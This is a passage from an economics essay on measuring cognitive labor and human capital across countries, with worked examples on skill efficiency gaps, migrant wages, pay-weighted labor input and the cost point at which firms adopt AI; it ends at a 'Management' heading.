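Suppose cognitive workers are the skilled group and their shares of hours are also their shares of workers, so that A has 60 cognitive workers out of 100 and B has 25. Suppose too that they earn twice as much as other workers in both countries. At an elasticity of 1.5, the exponent is 3 on the wage ratio and 2 on the ratio of cognitive to other workers. The relative efficiency of cognitive workers is then 2³ × (60/40)² = 18 in A and 2³ × (25/75)² = 0.89 in B, a 20-fold gap.

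The gap is so large because A has 4.5 times as many cognitive workers per manual worker as B. With an elasticity of 1.5, that abundance should have pushed their premium far below B's. It has not, so the formula implies that A's cognitive workers are much more efficient. With a higher elasticity, abundance lowers the premium less, so the implied difference in efficiency is smaller.

| Elasticity | Relative efficiency in A | Relative efficiency in B | A's divided by B's |
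|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 | 0.89 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.33 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 1.63 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.63 | 1.81 | 1.5 |
| Infinite | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The same pattern appears in real countries, because rich countries have many more skilled workers than poor ones but similar skill premiums. Hannes Malmberg used separate evidence, the skill intensity of countries' manufactured exports and imports, and also found differences in the productivity of skilled labor. Economists mostly agree that the gap exists but disagree about whether it comes from the workers or from the places where they work.

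### The dispute over the gap

Jones attributes the productivity difference to the workers themselves. On that interpretation, A's total labor input is 7.4 times B's at an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. Adding the efficiency units, with each cognitive worker counted as two, gives a ratio of only 1.28 (160 to 125).

Jones's main example compares Israel with Kenya, at the 85th and 15th percentiles of income per worker in the data. Israel's income per worker was 16.9 times Kenya's, and its capital per worker was 43.9 times Kenya's. Adding efficiency units makes Israel's human capital 1.33 times Kenya's. With a capital share of one-third, capital and human capital then explain a factor of 43.9^(1/3) × 1.33^(2/3) = 4.3, which is 25 percent of 16.9. At an elasticity of substitution of 1.54, Israel's human capital is 10.5 times Kenya's. Capital and human capital then explain a factor of 43.9^(1/3)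 × 10.5^(2/3) = 16.9, which leaves no difference in TFP. Across a wider set of pairs of rich and poor countries, the elasticity that leaves no difference in TFP averages 1.55.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. Capital and human capital explain 163 percent of the gap between Israel and Kenya at an elasticity of 1.4, 88 percent at 1.6, and 54 percent at 2. Labor economists consider all three values plausible.

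Jones's explanation is that workers raise one another's productivity. Orderlies are more productive in a hospital with doctors, and farmhands are more productive when experts choose the seed and the irrigation. Adding efficiency units misses this because it values everyone in units of unskilled labor without accounting for how an unskilled worker's productivity depends on their colleagues.

Caselli and Ciccone (2019), in *The Human Capital Stock*, a comment with the same title as Jones's paper, argue that this explanation is wrong. More doctors do make orderlies more productive, but each additional doctor also becomes less productive, and the loss outweighs the gain. They separated two changes that Jones had made together:

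| Change to Kenya's workforce | Human capital multiplies by, at elasticity 1.5 | By, if workers are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's mix of skilled and unskilled workers | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Israel's mix and Israel's relative efficiency | 11.7 | 1.3 |

The whole effect at 1.5 comes from giving Kenya's skilled workers Israel's efficiency. The same pattern appears in the invented countries. If B had A's mix of workers but kept its efficiency of 0.89, its labor input would rise by only 7 percent.

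Caselli and Ciccone then question whether efficiency is a property of workers at all. If rich countries use robots that engineers operate, and poor countries use assembly lines that need few engineers, engineers in rich countries will look more efficient even if their training is identical. Trade and reliable contract enforcement can also favor industries that employ many skilled workers. If these conditions explain the entire efficiency gap, human capital accounts for none of the income difference between countries at an elasticity around 1.5.

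Their test is to work out what would happen if skilled workers moved from rich countries to poor ones. With average pay of $30 an hour in A and $3 in B, and a premium of 2, cognitive workers earn $37.50 in A and $4.80 in B. If the 20-fold efficiency gap comes from the workers themselves, one who moved from A to B would supply 20 times as much as a local colleague and earn about $97 an hour. If the gap comes from their surroundings, the same worker would earn $4.80.

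Caselli and Ciccone calculate that, at an elasticity of 1.5, a skilled worker moving from Israel to Kenya would earn 12.1 times the Israeli wage if the gap in skilled workers' productivity came entirely from the workers, and 0.14 times if it came from their surroundings. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that skilled workers move almost exclusively from poor countries to rich ones.

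The test is strong evidence against Jones's most striking result but little evidence against milder versions of it. The implied raise falls to 1.8 times at an elasticity of 1.8, and at 2 the worker would lose slightly by moving. At an elasticity of 2, Jones's method still explains 54 percent of the income gap, about twice as much as adding efficiency units does.

Jones replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*, but the exchange did not produce agreement. The 2014 paper already contained two arguments relevant to the criticism. One is that natural experiments put the return to schooling at about 10 percent a year in both rich and poor countries, so schooling itself causes the gain. This does not settle the dispute, because schooling could raise pay only where the surroundings reward it. The other is that skilled migrants often change occupation. An engineer from a poor country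 may drive a taxi in a rich one, which Jones interprets as evidence of weak engineering skills, but language, licensing and discrimination could produce the same outcome.

### What migrants' wages show

Migrants offer a better test because they keep their skills when their surroundings change. *Human Capital and Development Accounting* (Hendricks and Schoellman, 2018) uses three datasets that record immigrants' wages before and after they moved to the United States. Comparing the same person's pay in two countries removes the problem that migrants may be more able than people who stay.

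Their most important comparison covers migrants from countries with less than a quarter of US output per worker. In the median country of this group, output per worker is less than a tenth of the US level, a gap of 10.7 times. Migrants' wages rise about threefold when they move. If workers were perfect substitutes, human capital's share of the gap would be

share = 1 − ln(wage gain) / ln(output gap)

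which is 1 − ln 3 / ln 10.7 = 0.54. A tenfold raise would have shown that the surroundings account for almost everything, and no raise at all would have shown that people do. The 2018 estimate of human capital's share was about 60 percent.

Comparing the raises of skilled and unskilled migrants can show whether the gap in the relative efficiency of skilled workers comes from the workers or from their surroundings, which the average raise cannot show. A manual worker who moves from B to A goes from earning $2.40 an hour to $18.75, or 7.8 times as much. If the 20-fold gap comes from the workers, B's cognitive workers arrive with a twentieth of their new colleagues' skill and earn $1.85 an hour, less than they did at home. If it comes from the surroundings, they earn $37.50, also 7.8 times as much as before. The factor by which pay changes is therefore 20 times as large for manual workers as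 for cognitive workers in the first case, and the same for both in the second.

Hendricks and Schoellman (2023), in *Skilled Labor Productivity and Cross-Country Income Differences*, used the earlier wage data to measure this difference. The table below counts everyone with at least some college as skilled:

| United States against the median poor country | No college | Some college or more |
|---|---|---|
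| Gap in wages between the countries | 7.3 times | 7.3 times |
| Wage gain for those who migrate | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Gap in human capital that remains | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |

Unskilled migrants gain 1.43 times as much as skilled ones, which is 12 percent of the way from 1 to 20 on a logarithmic scale. The invented countries are a fair guide here because the relative supply of skilled workers differs between them by a factor of 4.5, almost the same as in the real data. Hendricks and Schoellman also find that, at an elasticity of 1.5, workers' own skills account for 12 percent of the gap in relative efficiency, and technology that favors skilled workers accounts for the other 88 percent. At an elasticity of 2, the share due to workers' own skills rises to 24 percent.

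Federico Rossi reached nearly the same result with a different comparison. *The Relative Efficiency of Skilled Labor across Countries* (2022) compares the US wages of educated and less educated immigrants who went to school in their home countries. An earlier version attributed about 90 percent of the gap in relative efficiency to technology. This is a share of the efficiency gap, so it does not mean human capital explains only 10 percent of income differences.

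The distinction explains how Hendricks and Schoellman can side mostly with Caselli and Ciccone about skilled workers and still attribute about 60 percent of the income gap to human capital. Americans have more human capital than people in poor countries at every level of schooling. With some college as the cutoff for skilled labor, that general difference accounts for 54 of the 60 points and imperfect substitution for only 6. Physical capital accounts for another 4 percent of the gap and TFP for 36.

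Across versions of Hendricks and Schoellman's model, human capital's share ranges from one-half to three-quarters. Part of this share is indirect, because they count the extra investment that skilled workforces attract as a contribution of human capital. Their main model also counts the effect of skilled workers on firms' choice of technology. Firms in that model choose more skill-intensive methods when skilled workers are plentiful, which is mathematically equivalent to a higher elasticity of substitution. They estimate this long-run elasticity at 4.5 to 7.8, compared with the 1 to 2 that researchers find over shorter periods within countries.

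The wage data have weaknesses. Migrants' first jobs in the United States pay on average 16 percent less than their old jobs would pay there, and those who keep the same occupation or come from English-speaking countries gain 10 to 20 percent more than others. Raising all wage gains by 20 percent would cut human capital's share by about 8 points. The surveys also include few people without secondary education, but correcting for that changes the result only modestly. People who expect a large raise are more likely to migrate, which probably biases the measured gains upward and human capital's share downward.

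Gaps in human capital are the most useful numbers for a human baseline. A college-educated worker in the median poor country supplies about 0.28 times the portable skill of an American one, much less than the two-thirds implied by Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin's comparison of graduates. Using 0.28 instead of two-thirds for the roughly 0.34 billion cognitive worker-years in lower-middle- and low-income countries reduces the world's effective total by about 0.13 billion. The comparison of graduates is the safer guide to university-trained professionals, because the 0.28 figure also covers people who started college and did not finish, and it relies on output per worker to infer how much pay differs between countries.

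The choice of elasticity should depend on the forecast. Comparisons of countries that have had decades to adapt to their workforces should use the long-run elasticity. At an elasticity of 5, A's labor input is 1.6 times B's, while a simple sum gives 1.28, which understates the ratio by a fifth. Forecasts of the first few years after a sudden change in the supply of cognitive work should use the lower range of elasticities, where a simple sum can be badly wrong.

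### What the dispute implies for AI

These studies are of people, so applying them to AI is an inference. If a lack of skilled workers limits output in poor countries, AI that supplies the skill could raise output there enormously. If workers' surroundings are the limit, they will limit AI workers too.

Suppose B's 100 workers gain ten AI agents, each able to do the work of one of A's cognitive workers. The agents are perfect substitutes for cognitive workers but not for manual ones. The elasticity of substitution between cognitive and manual work is 1.5, the labor share is 60 percent and capital stays fixed.

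| Who owns the efficiency gap | Each agent equals this many of B's cognitive workers | Rise in B's output | B's skill premium afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workers, as Jones assumes | 20 | 92% | 0.5 |
| Both, using the migrants' wages | 3.5 | 26% | 1.1 |
| The surroundings, as in Caselli and Ciccone's alternative | 1 | 9% | 1.6 |

The same ten agents would raise A's output by about 7 percent. Poor countries therefore gain more in percentage terms under every assumption, because cognitive work is scarcer there, but how much more depends almost entirely on what the gap is attributed to. The middle row is the best supported. Its result also depends little on the elasticity, since the rise is 29 percent at an elasticity of 5.

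A premium below 1 means that cognitive workers would earn less than manual workers. Many would then switch to manual jobs, which the first row doesn't account for. Caselli and Ciccone's calculations have the same limitation, because they don't let skilled workers take unskilled jobs.

Human migrants are an imperfect guide to AI, though, because an AI agent may bring some of a worker's surroundings with it, such as software, engineering methods and knowledge of how efficient firms organize their work. It cannot bring reliable courts, good roads or electricity, and human capacity also goes unused where these are missing. The more of the gap technology explains, the more of it AI could close, but migrants' wages do not separate the effects of technology from those of institutions.

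In Jones's interpretation, poor countries lack high-quality skilled workers, so training more people to the present standard may achieve little. Jones writes that giving Congo's workers as many years of schooling as American workers have would not necessarily raise incomes to American levels, and that producing more skilled workers of the current quality might even be counterproductive. By the same reasoning, many weak AI agents would not substitute for a smaller number of very capable ones.

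### Models in which AI replaces some workers and complements others

Two recent models by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka apply similar reasoning to AI. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, where AI helps manual workers more than cognitive ones, more AI lowers the relative wage of cognitive workers whether it is a tool for them or a replacement. The best tax policy in the model is to subsidize AI and tax traditional capital until cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, and then to do the opposite.

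In the example, B's premium falls below 1 only if the efficiency gap comes from the workers themselves. Two governments that receive the same number of AI agents could therefore get opposite advice on taxing them, depending on why their skilled workers had been less productive than those abroad.

The other model uses the CES formula for human and AI cognitive work. Growiec and colleagues combine them as

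S = (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

S is total cognitive input, H is human cognitive work, β is the weight on human work, and ω is (ε−1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution, so ω is negative when ε is below 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and AI supplies 100 times as much work as people do. If ε is 0.5, then ω is −1 and S is just under 2H, and more AI cannot raise it above 2H. If ε is 2, then ω is 0.5 and S is about 30H, and it keeps growing as AI supplies more work.

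Growiec and colleagues also describe a transition period in which both cases hold at once. People remain necessary for some essential tasks, while AI can do the others alone. A legal team might need a human to negotiate while AI reviews all the documents. The same AI would then make negotiators' hours more valuable and document reviewers' hours less valuable.

H is a single number in this formula, so a forecaster has to combine all human workers into one total. Summing their efficiency units would treat an hour of negotiating as replaceable by enough hours of document review, so the model would overstate the supply of labor for work that AI cannot do. Suppose a country has 10 negotiators and 90 document reviewers, each worth one efficiency unit. H would be 100, but once AI can review documents, only the 10 negotiators would limit the country's output, at least until some reviewers learn to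 negotiate. A forecaster who expects AI to affect groups of workers this differently needs a separate baseline for each group.

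## Measuring labor by what it earns

Negotiating and document review have no common physical unit, but employers pay for both in dollars. If competition pushes each wage toward what the worker adds to output, a forecaster can combine any mix of work by adding up pay, without data on schooling or test scores.

### Weighting hours by pay

Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) that economists had overstated productivity growth by measuring inputs badly, for instance by adding up hours without regard to who worked them. The remedy is to sort workers into groups and weight each group's hours by its share of total pay:

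growth of labor input = sum over groups of (group's share of the wage bill × growth of its hours)

Each share is the average of its values in the two years being compared, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Subtracting the growth of unweighted hours leaves the growth of labor composition, the part that comes from changes in who is working.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method in its official productivity figures for private business. It groups workers by age, education and gender, and it includes the hours of self-employed and unpaid family workers. According to the bureau's *New Method for Estimating Labor Composition for Total Factor Productivity Measurement*, the figures for major industries have combined data from two household surveys since November 2022.

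Suppose, as before, that cognitive workers in country A earn $37.50 an hour and others earn $18.75, so the 60 cognitive workers out of 100 receive 75 percent of the pay. Five manual workers then move into cognitive jobs and keep the same hours. In logarithms, cognitive hours rise by 8.0 percent and other hours fall by 13.4 percent. Weighted by each group's average pay share before and after the move, labor input grows by 0.769 × 8.0 − 0.231 × 13.4 = 3.1 percent, although total hours are unchanged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics growth accounts multiply the change in labor composition by labor's share of costs, so at a 60 percent share the move adds about 1.8 percent to output per hour.

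In its official measures for detailed industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still adds up hours without weighting them by pay. This can mislead anyone looking for AI's effects in the productivity data. If a firm lays off junior staff and keeps senior staff, output per hour rises partly because the remaining workers are more skilled, and that gain appears as higher TFP in the detailed figures.

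Weighting labor by pay also reflects influences on pay other than workers' capability. Where women earn less than equally capable men, a rise in women's share of hours lowers the measured quality of labor.

The index works best for tracking one economy over time. If the same formula is used to compare A with B, averaging the two countries' pay shares, A's total labor input is only 2.5 percent larger than B's. A works 19 percent fewer hours, but its richer mix of jobs slightly more than offsets the difference. The formula uses only shares of pay, so it leaves out the tenfold difference in hourly pay and assumes that a cognitive worker in B supplies as much labor per hour as one in A. Sorting workers into finer groups would widen the gap between the countries, but workers of the same age and schooling would still count equally in both.

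### The value of a working life

Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni developed a method in the late 1980s that keeps the level of pay. They valued a worker as an investor values a rental building, by the income still to come. Mallatt (2026), in *An Accounting Framework for Human Capital*, applies it to the United States for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP. Her calculation starts with the oldest workers, aged 80, whose remaining earnings are simply this year's pay, and then works backward one year of age at a time:

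V(a, e) = y(a, e) + s(a) × (1+g)/(1+r) × [(1−p) × V(a+1, e) + p × V(a+1, e+1)]

V is the value of a person of age a with e years of education, and y is the average pay of such people this year. s is the probability of surviving to the next birthday, g is wage growth, and r is the discount rate, which makes distant income count for less. p is the chance of completing another year of education, which Mallatt sets to zero from age 35. She uses 4 percent for r and 2 percent for g and calculates V separately for men and women. The national stock is the sum of each V multiplied by the number of people in that group.

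The value of a worker's future earnings depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. Suppose a worker in A earns $51,000 a year and has 30 working years left. At a 4 percent discount rate, with no wage growth and no risk of death, her future earnings are worth 18.0 times her annual pay, or about $917,000. Wage growth of 2 percent a year raises that to $1.17 million. On the first set of assumptions, the future earnings of a worker in B who earns $6,300 a year are worth $113,000, or $101,000 if 1 percent of workers die each year.

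Abraham and Mallatt's review *Measuring Human Capital* (2022) collects real cases of the same sensitivity. One estimate of the value that Americans' education added to future earnings in 2009 was $21.0 trillion with 2 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, but $3.1 trillion with 1 percent growth and a 12 percent discount rate.

Estimates also depend on whether they count time outside paid work. Michael Christian included a value for it and put the total US stock of human capital in 2009 at about $750 trillion, roughly 50 times that year's GDP. Mallatt counts only paid work, as most recent studies do, and finds a US stock at least as large as the country's stock of other capital.

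The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) applies the lifetime-income method to people aged 15 to 65 in 151 countries. It discounts future income at 4 percent and assumes no wage growth, because it also holds the future income from oil fields and forests constant. Pay for each age, sex and education group comes from household surveys. The method assumes that a 30-year-old man will earn at 50 what 50-year-old men with the same schooling earn now.

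Human capital made up 60 percent of the world's wealth in 2020 by this measure, slightly less than in 1995. Hamilton and Liu (2014), in *Human Capital, Tangible Wealth, and the Intangible Capital Residual*, found 62 percent for thirteen mostly rich countries. In the World Bank's results, human capital per person is $331,418 in high-income OECD countries and $5,215 in low-income countries, a ratio of 64. By HCI+, expected productivity is 3.9 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries. The ratio of 64 also reflects age structure and everything besides skill that raises pay in rich countries.

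The bigger problem for a human baseline is that lifetime income is the sum of future pay, while an automation forecast needs the work people do this year. Under the Bank's assumptions, and ignoring deaths, a 20-year-old counts as 21.5 years of pay and a 55-year-old on the same wage as only 8.4. Two countries that did identical work this year could differ by a factor of 2.6 in measured human capital because one had a younger workforce. The method also projects today's pattern of pay by age and schooling decades ahead, and that is the pattern AI is most likely to disturb. The estimates are better suited to showing how much wealth households could lose or gain if AI changes wages.

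The Bank's inflation-adjusted series is also limited because it tracks growth over time by multiplying the labor force by the Penn World Table's human capital index, which counts schooling but not how much people learn. The series shows a 9 percent rise in the world's human capital per person from 1995 to 2020.

### The wage bill for cognitive work

The simplest money measure is what employers pay for cognitive work in a year. For the United States, Korinek and colleagues' figures give a quick estimate. Labor receives 60 percent of GDP, and cognitive occupations, by their definition, employ 62.4 percent of workers:

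0.60 × 0.624 = 0.374

Cognitive work therefore accounts for about 37 percent of GDP, or roughly $11 trillion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

This estimate is probably too low because it weights all workers equally, and cognitive workers earn more than average. If they earn 1.5 times as much as other workers, their share of pay is 0.624 × 1.5 / (0.624 × 1.5 + 0.376) = 71 percent, and cognitive work accounts for 43 percent of GDP. If they earn twice as much, it accounts for 46 percent.

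A figure built from a wage survey should also include benefits, such as employers' contributions to health insurance and pensions. Mallatt multiplies earnings by 1.235 to allow for them. The 60 percent labor share already includes them.

The year used for the weights also matters. Korinek and colleagues fix their weights at their 2024 values, which they describe as the last year before the use of language models spread. A baseline that used each year's actual pay would shrink if AI pushed down accountants' wages, even if accountants did as much work as before.

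Measuring labor by pay also raises the cognitive share of the world's work. North America holds 34 percent of the world's human capital by the World Bank's lifetime-earnings measure, Europe and Central Asia 27 percent, East Asia and the Pacific 27 percent, and the remaining regions 12 percent. If annual pay divides the same way, and cognitive work earns 60 percent of it in the first two regions, 45 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, and 30 percent elsewhere, then cognitive work earns about 52 percent of the world's labor income. The earlier middle estimate of its share of hours was 32 percent. These regional cognitive shares are assumptions, but cognitive work's share of pay is almost certainly larger than its share of hours, because most highly paid workers live where cognitive jobs are common.

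In the invented countries, average pay is $30 an hour in A and $3 in B. The wage bill for A's 102,000 cognitive hours is $3.06 million and the bill for B's 52,500 is $157,500, which makes A's cognitive labor 19.4 times B's. No other measure so far has put the two countries nearly as far apart. The ratio depends on how the analyst handles several details:

| Method | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
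| Average pay | $3,060,000 | $157,500 | 19.4 |
| Cognitive workers earn twice what others do | $3,825,000 | $252,000 | 15.2 |
| Average pay, with B's prices a third of A's | $3,060,000 | $472,500 | 6.5 |
| Average pay, employees only, if 30 percent of B's cognitive hours are employees' | $3,060,000 | $47,250 | 65 |

The second row narrows the gap because B's cognitive workers are scarce and so earn well above the national average.

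### What a wage contains

Pay has advantages as a measure of skill. Employers and customers spend their own money, so a wage reflects abilities that no school test covers, such as a surgeon's steadiness or a salesperson's judgment of a client. Governments collect wage data every year, and totals in dollars can be compared directly with spending on AI. Within one city and one industry, differences in pay are probably the best guide to differences in output.

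Wages differ between countries for many reasons besides skill. In the production function with a capital share of 0.4, a worker with ten times as much equipment and building space earns 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as much, even with identical abilities. The World Bank acknowledges that a shortage of produced capital lowers the measured human capital of low-income countries. The effect of location is even clearer. The migrants Hendricks and Schoellman studied earned about three times as much after moving to the United States, so a wage-based measure would triple their human capital on arrival.

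Hendricks and Schoellman estimate that human capital accounts for 60 percent of the income gap between rich and poor countries. If the same share applies to the pay gap between A and B, an hour in A contains 10^0.6 = 4.0 times as much skill as an hour in B. A's cognitive labor is then 7.7 times B's, and the rest of the 19.4-fold gap comes from machines, technology and institutions.

Bargaining power and rules also affect wages. A union that wins a 10 percent raise increases its members' measured human capital by 10 percent, and a licensing law that raises pay by keeping competitors out has the same kind of effect. Governments set the pay of many teachers and nurses by budget instead of by what an hour of their work is worth. The World Bank puts women's human capital at 57 percent of men's worldwide. Raising it to equality would increase the world total by 43/157, or 27 percent. The Bank reports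 21 percent because it divides by the total after equality instead of the present total. Part of the gap reflects women's lower employment, but equal pay alone would raise the total even if no one's skills changed.

A wage bill can also move in the opposite direction from the amount of labor. Under the CES formula for two kinds of workers, the ratio of cognitive workers' total pay to other workers' total pay is proportional to the ratio of their efficiency units raised to the power (ε−1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1.5, losing half of all cognitive workers cuts the pay ratio by only 21 percent, because the remaining ones become scarcer and earn more. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same loss doubles the pay ratio, so a forecaster who looked only at pay would conclude that the supply of cognitive labor had grown.

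The self-employed have no wage. A shopkeeper's income pays for her work, for the use of her shop and stock, and sometimes for the labor of relatives. Suppose a trader in B makes $7,000 a year from 2,100 hours of work and owns $10,000 of equipment and goods. Counting all of her income as labor income gives $3.33 an hour. If her capital earns 11.5 percent a year, the rate Korinek and colleagues use for the United States before depreciation, then $1,150 of her income is a return on capital and her labor earns $2.79 an hour.

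Leaving out the self-employed causes a much larger error in a country where most workers have no employer, as the last row of the table shows. The World Bank avoids this by scaling its survey earnings to national totals for employees and the self-employed together, but the split of a small business's income between work and capital still has to be estimated.

Analysts also have to choose an exchange rate. The market rate is the rate at which banks swap currencies. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) is the rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. PPP usually makes poor countries look less poor, because haircuts, rent and bus fares are cheap there. Abraham and Mallatt note that the World Bank used market rates for its 2018 wealth estimates, while the United Nations Environment Programme used PPP for its human capital estimates. The logarithms of the two sets of estimates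 have a correlation of only 0.81 across countries, though the sets also differ because the United Nations counted people whether or not they work for pay.

PPP is better for comparing how much work two countries do, because B's $3 buys more there than it would in A. It is still a rough fit, because a basket of consumer goods does not measure what an hour of labor contributes to production. Diewert and Inklaar's *Using PPPs in the World Bank's Changing Wealth of Nations* describes a production-based alternative that would estimate each asset's contribution to output directly. The market exchange rate is the right one for deciding whether a firm will buy AI, because the firm has to pay a foreign supplier in dollars.

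### AI's price and the local wage

In Korinek and colleagues' model, each instance of a task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. A worker's cost is the wage divided by output per hour, and a machine's cost is its rental price divided by its output. Economists call the point where these costs are equal the adoption margin. Chips trade on a world market and AI companies sell much of their service at similar prices everywhere, but wages vary from place to place.

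Suppose AI can do an hour of the invented countries' cognitive work for $20. A firm in A, where the wage is $30, would save $10 an hour by using AI, and a firm in B, where the wage is $3, would lose $17. AI would then be cheaper than people for 66 percent of the two countries' combined cognitive hours, but those hours earn 95 percent of their combined cognitive pay. Measuring by pay therefore makes AI's reach look nearly complete, even though people are still cheaper for about a third of the hours.

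The price of AI has to fall another 85 percent before B's firms break even. A drop from $30 to $3 is tenfold, or 3.3 halvings. If the price halves every year, B's firms break even 3.3 years after A's, and if it halves every six months, they break even 20 months after.

Those delays assume that an hour of work accomplishes the same amount in A and B. If B's worker is less productive, AI replaces more of her hours for the same price. Using raw schooling as the measure of skill, B's hour is worth 0.55 of A's, so the work that A's employee does in an hour costs $5.45 in B, and the delay falls to 2.5 halvings. If A's worker has four times as much skill, as the migrant evidence suggests, that work costs $12 in B and the delay is 1.3 halvings. Low wages delay automation only to the extent that they reflect something other than low productivity, so if the whole pay gap came from skill, firms in both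 countries would adopt AI at the same time.

Other costs lengthen the delay. Suppose AI does the hour's work for $2 but somebody must spend six minutes checking the result. The total cost is $5.00 in A, a saving of 83 percent, and $2.30 in B, a saving of 23 percent. Checking is cheaper in B, but a firm there has much less left over to pay for new software, training and the risk of mistakes. AI companies could charge less in poorer countries, though their own costs for chips and electricity limit how much they can cut prices.

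Korinek and colleagues point out that when a task is automated, its entire pay moves to capital, however small the saving. If AI can do an hour of work for $27 that earns a worker in A $30, workers lose $30 of income and the economy saves $3 of resources. A forecast that 10 percent of the cognitive wage bill will move to AI therefore estimates the pay workers stand to lose, but not the gain in output, which depends on how far the price of AI has fallen below the wage.

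## Unused capacity: institutions, firms and connectivity

The last factor in the identity for effective cognitive labor is the share of capacity used, which falls when, for example, a chemist works as a taxi driver. No country publishes a figure for it, so economists have estimated the losses from particular barriers separately. Adding their estimates would overstate the total loss, because the same person may face a closed profession, a bad manager and no internet connection.

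### Barriers to occupations

White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much of US growth over those fifty years came from women and Black men entering such occupations. They assume that the groups' relative talent for law or medicine did not change over time, so something other than ability kept women out of law in 1960. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952 and could find work only as a legal secretary.

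In the model, people have a different talent for each occupation and choose the one that rewards them best. Employers may pay some groups less than they produce. Training may cost those groups more, for instance because colleges turn them away or parents spend more on sons. They may also dislike an occupation or face social norms against it. The share of a group that enters an occupation is

share = (reward in that occupation)^θ ÷ sum over all occupations of (reward)^θ

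where θ is higher when a person's talents vary less between occupations. Hsieh and colleagues use a value of 2.

Suppose there are only two occupations, law and clerical work, and men split evenly between them. Employers pay women clerks the full value of what they produce but pay women lawyers only half. The share of women who choose law is then 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 20 percent. These women are on average 1.58 times as productive as the male lawyers, so they earn 0.5 × 1.58 = 79 percent of the men's pay. Women clerks also earn 79 percent of what male clerks earn, because many of them would have been more productive as lawyers.

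The barrier shows up in the occupational shares but not in the pay gaps, which alone would suggest that the two occupations treat women equally. Hsieh and colleagues therefore rely more on the shares than on wages. The pay gap also overstates the difference in output, since women in the example earn 21 percent less than men but produce only 5 percent less.

They separated training barriers from employer discrimination by tracking each generation's pay as its members aged. Exclusion from medical school affects one generation for life, while hiring discrimination affects workers of all ages at once. The table gives their main estimates.

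| US growth from 1960 to 2010 | Share due to falling barriers |
|---|---|
| Market output per person | 41.5% |
| Market output per worker | 24.0% |
| Output per person, including work at home | 32.7% |
| Labor force participation | 90.4% |

The second row is the most useful for estimating quality per hour, because the first includes the output of women who took paid jobs. The share employed already includes these women, so using the first row would count them twice. Falling barriers to training account for most of the gain in output per person. The decline in employer discrimination alone would have lowered output per worker, because it drew people with less talent for paid work into the market.

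The 41.5 percent estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The share falls to about a fifth if people choose occupations by taste alone and are equally able in every job, and to 22 percent if occupations substitute poorly for one another. A back-of-the-envelope calculation by Hsieh and colleagues attributes only 12 percent of growth in total output, including work at home, to falling barriers, compared with 33 percent in their full model. They estimate that removing every barrier that remained in 2010 would raise GDP by 9.9 percent, so this source of unused capacity is now fairly small in the United States.

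### Women outside the labor force

Unused capacity is much larger where few women have paid work. By Gethin and Saez's figures, world employment would grow by about a fifth if women's employment rate rose to match men's.

Lower employment is also why women score below men on HCI+. Closing that gap would raise women's future earnings by 56 percent in South Asia and by 70 percent in the combined region of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to the World Bank's *The Human Capital Index Plus* (2026).

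Those figures count only paid work. When Hsieh and colleagues include work at home, the share of growth they attribute to falling barriers drops by nine percentage points.

David Cuberes and Marc Teignier modeled a further loss in *Aggregate Effects of Gender Gaps in the Labor Market* (2016). They assumed that men and women have the same distribution of talent for running a business, then simulated what happens when some women cannot work or become employers. In their model, gender gaps cost the average OECD country 15 percent of its income, and two-fifths of that loss came from excluding women who would have run firms. Counts of missing hours leave out these lost managers and founders, as well as the children who would have become inventors.

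### Workers in the wrong firms

A country can also waste skill by keeping good workers in bad firms, or by dividing them badly between equally good ones. Suppose two equally capable firms have 100 equally capable workers between them, and each firm's output rises with the 0.6 power of its workforce. If a political connection gets one firm 80 workers and leaves the other with 20, total output is 5 percent lower than with 50 in each, even though the workers are just as skilled.

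In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated how much productivity is lost when labor and capital don't move to the firms that would use them best. In their model, firms in the same industry should earn the same revenue per unit of labor and capital, because workers and investment move toward firms that earn more. They treated any remaining difference as evidence of barriers to that movement, such as cheap loans for state firms or limits on firm size. In China and India, plants near the top of the range earned about five times as much per unit of input as plants near the bottom, compared with 3.3 times in the United States. They estimated that narrowing the differences to the US level would have raised manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India.

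Some of the spread may be measurement error. Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane showed in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021) that errors in plants' reported revenue and inputs look just like misallocation. Correcting for them lowered the potential gains by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States. The US reduction is larger, so the correction does not make India look better by comparison.

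A critique by Martin Rotemberg and Kirk White weakens the comparison more. US Census staff edit implausible answers before researchers see them. Rotemberg and White found that treating both countries' data alike removes much of the gap between the countries. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker raised a different objection in *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation* (2014). Firms can't install or sell machines overnight, so returns to capital differ between firms in any volatile industry, even one with no distortions. Asker and his colleagues attributed 80 to 90 percent of the variation in the spread of returns across industries and countries to this cause.

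Some misallocation almost certainly remains, but forecasters shouldn't treat 40 to 60 percent as an established discount. The estimates also come from factories, which employ few of the world's lawyers, teachers and programmers.

### Management

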